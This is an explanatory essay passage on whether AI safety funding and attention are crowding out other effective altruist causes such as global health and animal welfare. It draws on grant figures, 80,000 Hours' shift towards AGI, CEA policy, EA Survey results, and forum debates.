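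Davis is right that long-term causes now get the largest share of Coefficient's money, but also treats Coefficient's grants as a measure of the whole movement. GiveWell's donors other than Coefficient gave $516 million in 2025, more than Coefficient gave to long-term risk in the figures Davis cites. Across all the organisations Moore surveyed, about half the money went to global health and 30% to catastrophic risks, so "just funding itself" is a poor description of the movement.

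Davis then argues that AI safety fails Coefficient's own tests. It is not tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making advanced AI safe. Much safety research has also made AI more capable, which most effective altruists consider dangerous. And with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, going public at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, Davis thinks AI safety is one of the least neglected problems in history.

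The valuation is weak evidence for that last claim. It is what investors will pay for a share of Anthropic's future profits, most of which they expect to come from selling AI. It is a poor measure of spending on AI safety, and Coefficient's test is about how much philanthropic money a problem attracts.

Coefficient's grants are better evidence for Davis's conclusion. Its annual AI safety commitments will have risen about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Under the logarithmic rule that Open Philanthropy used after FTX collapsed, a sixfold rise in the whole field's funding would mean that an extra dollar did only a sixth as much good as before, unless the problem had also become more important or more tractable. Coefficient's leaders believe both have happened, because AI is advancing faster than they expected and there is more useful research to fund.

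AI safety may lack grantmakers more than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post from Coefficient's AI grantmaking staff, says that when the team hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars "will just sit in an account for another year". A donor choosing where to send $1,000 might reasonably prefer a cause with staff ready to spend it.

### Money from AI companies

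Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 could change all these totals, because many of its shareholders have ties to effective altruism. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026), a fierce critic of the movement, expected the flotation to bring it "billions and billions of dollars". Moore, writing in May, thought these new donors might produce the largest expansion in funding yet, but was unsure when the money would arrive and how much of it they would give on effective altruist principles.

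Not all the donors Moore describes favour AI safety. Some have given to GiveWell for years, and others are working with organisations such as Coefficient on plans that include animal welfare, biosecurity and AI risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took Giving What We Can's 10% pledge as a student, but the pledge lets donors choose their causes. Moore doesn't estimate how much each cause will receive.

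Funders are already treating money that may come later from AI shares as a reason to spend more today. Oehlsen wants AI safety and biosecurity groups to grow now, because they need time to hire people before they can use much larger donations well. GiveWell, which also expects substantial new money, has roughly doubled its research team in two years, to 79 people.

How this affects other causes will depend partly on Good Ventures. If Anthropic's shareholders pay for much of AI safety, Good Ventures could spend more of its money on malaria or farm animals, or it could keep funding AI safety at the same rate and let the field grow. Berger wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy did not yet have clear principles for cases where one donor's gift frees up another donor's money.

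## Careers, attention and the case for concentrating on AI

In March 2025, the careers group 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also advised people on careers in global health, animal welfare, nuclear security and pandemic prevention. It argued in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, that few people are working on its risks, and that governments haven't settled the laws and norms around it. It concluded that most of the very best careers now involve AI, though it didn't think everyone should work on it.

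80,000 Hours also admitted that it would do "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI, so other causes "will be more neglected". This is crowding out in the strict sense, and the evidence for it is better than anything in the funding figures, because the organisation explained what it was giving up. Its writers had limited time, and every new article on another subject would have taken the place of one on AGI.

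The effect varied by programme. According to 80,000 Hours' *What 80k programmes will be delivering in the near-term*, about 40% of podcast episodes in the previous two years had focused on AI, and staff now expected about 80%, which would cut the share for other subjects from about 60% to 20%. The job board would list fewer roles in global health, climate change and animal welfare. Advisers would still talk to people interested in those causes, but would be choosier about whom they accepted. The headhunting service hardly changed, because it already concentrated on AI.

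### Objections to the shift

When 80,000 Hours posted the news on the forum, a user called Rockwell supported the new work but wanted it to have a separate name, with at least a small version of the old service kept running. Rockwell argued that smaller careers groups could not quickly match the trust and search ranking 80,000 Hours had built over thirteen years. Rockwell added that if AGI is five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast. Cody Fenwick, of 80,000 Hours, replied that a separate site was still possible, but that staff time was limited and the existing site didn't convey how urgent 80,000 Hours thought AI was.

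Another user, zdgroff, was disappointed despite working on AI full-time. zdgroff thought a group that recruits people through a general wish to do good would lose some of them by picking one cause, because about 30% of effective altruists say they would not have joined if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, accepted that the audience might shrink but thought the shift could still do more good overall, since some careers achieve far more than others.

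Other readers worried about how 80,000 Hours had made the decision and whether it could be reversed. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, written by a newcomer, said the change might be justified but expressed concern about the lack of transparency and outside input. untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours publicly promise to return to a broad focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a set amount or models missed a chosen benchmark by 2030.

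80,000 Hours had said it would look for signs that its strategy was failing. Its May 2026 strategy kept the focus on AI, including AI-enabled pandemics and extreme concentrations of power (80,000 Hours, 2026). 80,000 Hours still calls itself cause-neutral, because it would change its work if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem. But the 2026 strategy sets no threshold of the kind untanglerfish wanted.

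### The Centre for Effective Altruism's policy

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and the forum, instead promised to promote a way of thinking above any single cause (Robinson, 2024, *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*). People who care about the size of a problem, try to be impartial and admit trade-offs can change their priorities as the world changes, whereas a community built only around AI safety might not notice the next problem.

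Robinson's own career suggests that a policy of promoting effective altruist principles can itself move people towards AI, which may not reassure critics. While managing grants for human health and farm animals at Open Philanthropy, he considered AI safety a delusion of privileged people in tech. He changed his mind after many hours of discussion with effective altruists who shared his values. A friend who had talked to him about AI for years, without mentioning effective altruism, had not persuaded him.

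The policy doesn't give each cause equal time. At the Centre's main conferences in 2023, a third of the main-stage content covered questions common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risks (those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future), 21% about global health and 15% about animals, or roughly 43%, 14% and 10% of all main-stage content. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, but worried that it could get too much.

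Money was part of the reason, since most of the Centre's funding came from the Open Philanthropy team that pays for training and recruitment on catastrophic risks. Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animals. A funder's choice between portfolios can therefore affect which causes newcomers hear about, even if no health or animal charity loses a grant. Robinson hoped to find more varied funding, but he refused to divide attention among causes according to community surveys, partly because some respondents had thought harder about the question than others.

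The Centre for Effective Altruism has kept this policy. Its *Building sustainable momentum* reports that the number of people using its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after falling moderately over the previous two years. This growth figure doesn't show which causes the newcomers favour, but donors gave $9.9 million to the Centre's Animal Welfare Fund that year, almost as much as in the previous three years combined.

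The Centre currently measures its success in developing people by their careers. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, a departing member of the forum team expects that from 2027 the Centre's strategy will start to cover working out how to do the most good.

### What the surveys measure

The best figures on opinion come from the EA Survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities. Pedersen and Moss report about 1,850 responses in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*. Respondents rated how much priority each cause should have for resources, on a five-point scale from "not any resources" to "top priority".

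| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |

People could give several causes the top rating, so these figures are not shares of a vote. AI and global health had the same average rating, whereas global health was clearly ahead in 2015. Ratings for most causes rose until 2020 and then diverged. Since 2022, only AI and animal welfare have gained, while biosecurity has declined. Biosecurity's decline fits the complaint that AI has crowded out other causes, at least in people's opinions, but animal welfare has become more popular alongside AI.

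Respondents also divided the movement's resources among broad groups of causes. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that on average they gave 36.6% to people alive today, 35% to long-term causes and 24.3% to animals. With another 10% for other causes, these averages add up to slightly more than 100%. People who described themselves as highly engaged gave 38.9% to long-term causes and 29.6% to people alive today, while the less engaged gave 29.7% and 45.8%. A newcomer drawn by global health will therefore tend to meet people with other priorities, especially among the most involved members.

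It's harder to say whether anyone changed their mind. The average rating for AI could rise because people who preferred global health were persuaded or left the movement, or because new members already cared about AI. The 2022 survey, reported in *EA Survey cause prioritization*, had about 3,000 respondents, over a thousand more than in 2024, so the mix of people may well have changed. There is no later survey to check against, and a reader of Ballan's February 2026 summary asked why there had been none in 2025.

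In 2019, Rethink Priorities asked effective altruists about switching causes and found that 42% had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had left global poverty, and 54% had moved to the long-term future or catastrophic risks. So about a quarter of all respondents had moved away from global poverty. This is good evidence that the movement changes people's priorities, but it dates from before the recent growth of AI safety. People can also change their preferred cause without changing jobs, since a student who once favoured malaria charities might never have worked for one.

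The evidence on jobs is thinner. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports roughly 181 new placements through its job board, which the organisation identified partly by surveying 91 organisations. The total doesn't show what those people would otherwise have done.

Many people now working on AI safety would probably never have worked on another effective altruist cause. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, describes AI safety as becoming a separate movement with its own training programmes, which many people join because they care about AI. Barnes had hoped for a similar separation in 2023. Other causes could still lose future recruits. If a university's AI safety group replaces its effective altruism group, a student who might have gone into animal welfare may never hear of it, and no survey of effective altruists will count that student.

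### Whether short timelines make other work worthless

Some effective altruists go further than 80,000 Hours and argue that AI will transform the world so soon and so thoroughly that work on other causes is nearly worthless.

The optimistic argument for concentrating on AI is that a superintelligent AI that does what people want will soon end malaria and factory farming, so there is little point in working on them now. One reply is that preventing deaths for five years is worthwhile even if AI eradicates malaria in the sixth. Bednets last only about three years, so AI would have to arrive very quickly to make them a waste of money. Inventions also have to reach people, and cuts to American aid have disrupted the supply of HIV drugs that already work very well.

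Factory farming is a harder case. An AI that serves most people's present preferences might make it cheaper and larger. Optimists answer that AI could design much better ways to make meat substitutes, and that investors could build many factories at once, perhaps within a couple of years. Sceptics concede that factories may not be the obstacle, but they doubt that people will want to switch or that laws will let them. Animal advocates already work on changing those habits and laws.

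The pessimistic argument for concentrating on AI is that AI will kill everyone unless people prevent it, so nothing else matters. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is. The risk doesn't reduce the value of benefits that come before the catastrophe, but a project whose benefits would all come afterwards keeps 1 − *p* of its expected value, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe. Toby Ord's well-known estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century is one in ten, which would leave such a project with 90% of its value. A 95% chance would leave it with 5%.

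A third version of the argument is that nobody can predict what the world will need after AGI, so it's better to save money and wait. But waiting causes organisations to lose staff and expertise. Uncertainty also isn't a reason to abandon a plan if AI is as likely to help it as to harm it. If today's plans to help chickens will soon be obsolete, many of today's plans for AI safety will be too.

These replies rebut the claim that other causes are nearly worthless. A more moderate claim, that AI reduces the value of other work by 50–90%, is harder to dismiss, but it can't be a general rule because AI makes some work more valuable. Controls on the ingredients of biological weapons, for instance, matter more if AI can supply the expertise that attackers now lack.

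Forum readers objected that all this leaves out the strongest case for AI, which is that a person or a dollar does more good there than in other causes. A malaria programme could be as valuable as ever and still be the second-best choice. 80,000 Hours relies mainly on this argument, so showing that other work remains useful hardly affects its case. The argument would fail only if work on AI did not do more good than the alternatives.

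That comparison depends partly on whose lives count. In the 80,000 Hours thread, Michael Dickens argued that existential risk is probably the top priority only for people who accept longtermism (the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral aims) or something similar. Dickens thought that over the near term, work against factory farming looks much more cost-effective, and that GiveWell's top charities probably do too.

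Greg Colbourn suggested that spending a few billion dollars a year on campaigning for a pause in AI development might give everyone alive an extra year, at about $1 per year of healthy life. Open Philanthropy's bar for health grants in 2023 was about $50 for the same benefit. But Colbourn's figure assumes that the campaign would work and that everyone would otherwise die. If the chance of both were only one in fifty, the expected cost would also be $50. People who disagree about that chance can't settle the question by measurement, the way they could if they disagreed about malaria drugs.

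### Preparing global health for AI

In June 2026, Coefficient Giving tried to join the two causes by inviting proposals for work on global health and economic wellbeing in a world transformed by AI. Mousa (*Coefficient Giving RFP*, 2026) explains that global health donors have usually assumed the future will resemble the past. If AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years, the main obstacles might become clinical trials, regulators and delivery to poor countries, all of which take years to improve. AI could also hurt those countries by automating the outsourced office work that some of them rely on for growth.

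Mousa gives examples of suitable projects, including a quarterly tracker of outsourcing jobs and a new organisation to work on access to drugs that AI discovers. Grants can be up to $10 million and usually last two years. The call excludes AI tools for clinics, schools and farms, which Coefficient funds separately, and extinction risks, which the AI fund covers.

Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) puts the total at $10–30 million, far less than Coefficient has committed to either AI safety or GiveWell. But the call suggests that spending on AI and on global health may become hard to separate. A study of AI and outsourcing could be counted as global health even though concern about AI prompted it. If such work grew large enough to displace spending on bednets, a funder's total for global health would not show the change. A donor who cares only about the global poor might,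 though, think such work the best use of the money.

### Whether people still compare causes

Some effective altruists worry more about whether people still compare causes than about which cause is winning. In *Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?*, an essay posted to the forum as "The soul of EA is in trouble", the writer complains that people who settle on AI tend to stop asking what does the most good. The main example is 80,000 Hours, which used to compare causes and, in the writer's view, now treats that analysis as finished.

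The writer accepts that AI safety groups often have good reasons to drop the effective altruist label, because they need allies who don't share the philosophy, but thinks these groups risk gradually adopting their allies' goals. "AI safety" can mean preventing extinction or reducing petty fraud, and the writer has met people who finished an introductory course without learning that anyone worried about extinction. Regularly weighing AI work against suffering on factory farms or children dying of disease would force people to explain why their particular project matters more.

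The essay is more useful as a warning than as evidence, because the writer says the scene it describes is fictionalised. In that scene, a retreat of about 25 people, only three or four were vegetarian, and most nodded along to a talk on earning money to give away without engaging with it. Koehler called the challenge fairly central to effective altruism, but replied that people and organisations have always needed an intermediate goal. That is true of a malaria charity, which doesn't reconsider every year whether to work on farm animals instead. But people went to 80,000 Hours for help comparing causes, so the reply doesn't apply to it in the same way.

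MacAskill shares some of this concern but wants the movement to do more about AI. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), he proposes that effective altruism help with the whole transition to a world with AGI, rather than fade away or return to its original causes. Besides AI safety, this would include work on the welfare of AI systems, AI-enabled coups, mass persuasion, and the rules for settling space. The movement would also keep working on global health and animal welfare.

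He suggests some rough figures:

- At least 30% of the movement's teaching material would cover causes other than AI safety, pandemics, animal welfare and global health.
- About half of its online debate would concern the transition to a world with AGI.
- About 15% of its people would work mainly on the newer causes, rising to 30% or more, while at least half would keep them in mind as a possible move within a few years.

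MacAskill's case rests partly on the neglect of newer causes. AI safety has well-established training programmes, and some employers offer starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares, so it can attract people without the movement's help. The newer causes have almost no training programmes. This neglect is also the proposal's main weakness, as MacAskill acknowledges, because few organisations exist to employ anyone who wants to switch. For now, he expects most interested people to pursue other careers and wait.

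Whether the proposal would relieve the pressure on other causes or add to it depends on where the 15% came from, which MacAskill doesn't specify. If they came from AI safety, global health and animal welfare would lose nobody. If they came equally from every cause, both would lose people to questions even further from their own. MacAskill argues that AI is better understood as a set of predictions that affect every cause, and that people working on global development should be asking how the poor can share in the gains.

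MacAskill called effective altruism "intellectually adrift" and its forum underwhelming. One forum reader liked the idea of preparing for AGI but objected to judging the movement by how intellectually exciting it is. The reader argued that work doesn't have to be new to do a great deal of good, and that the movement should care more about what it achieves in the world than about leading in ideas.
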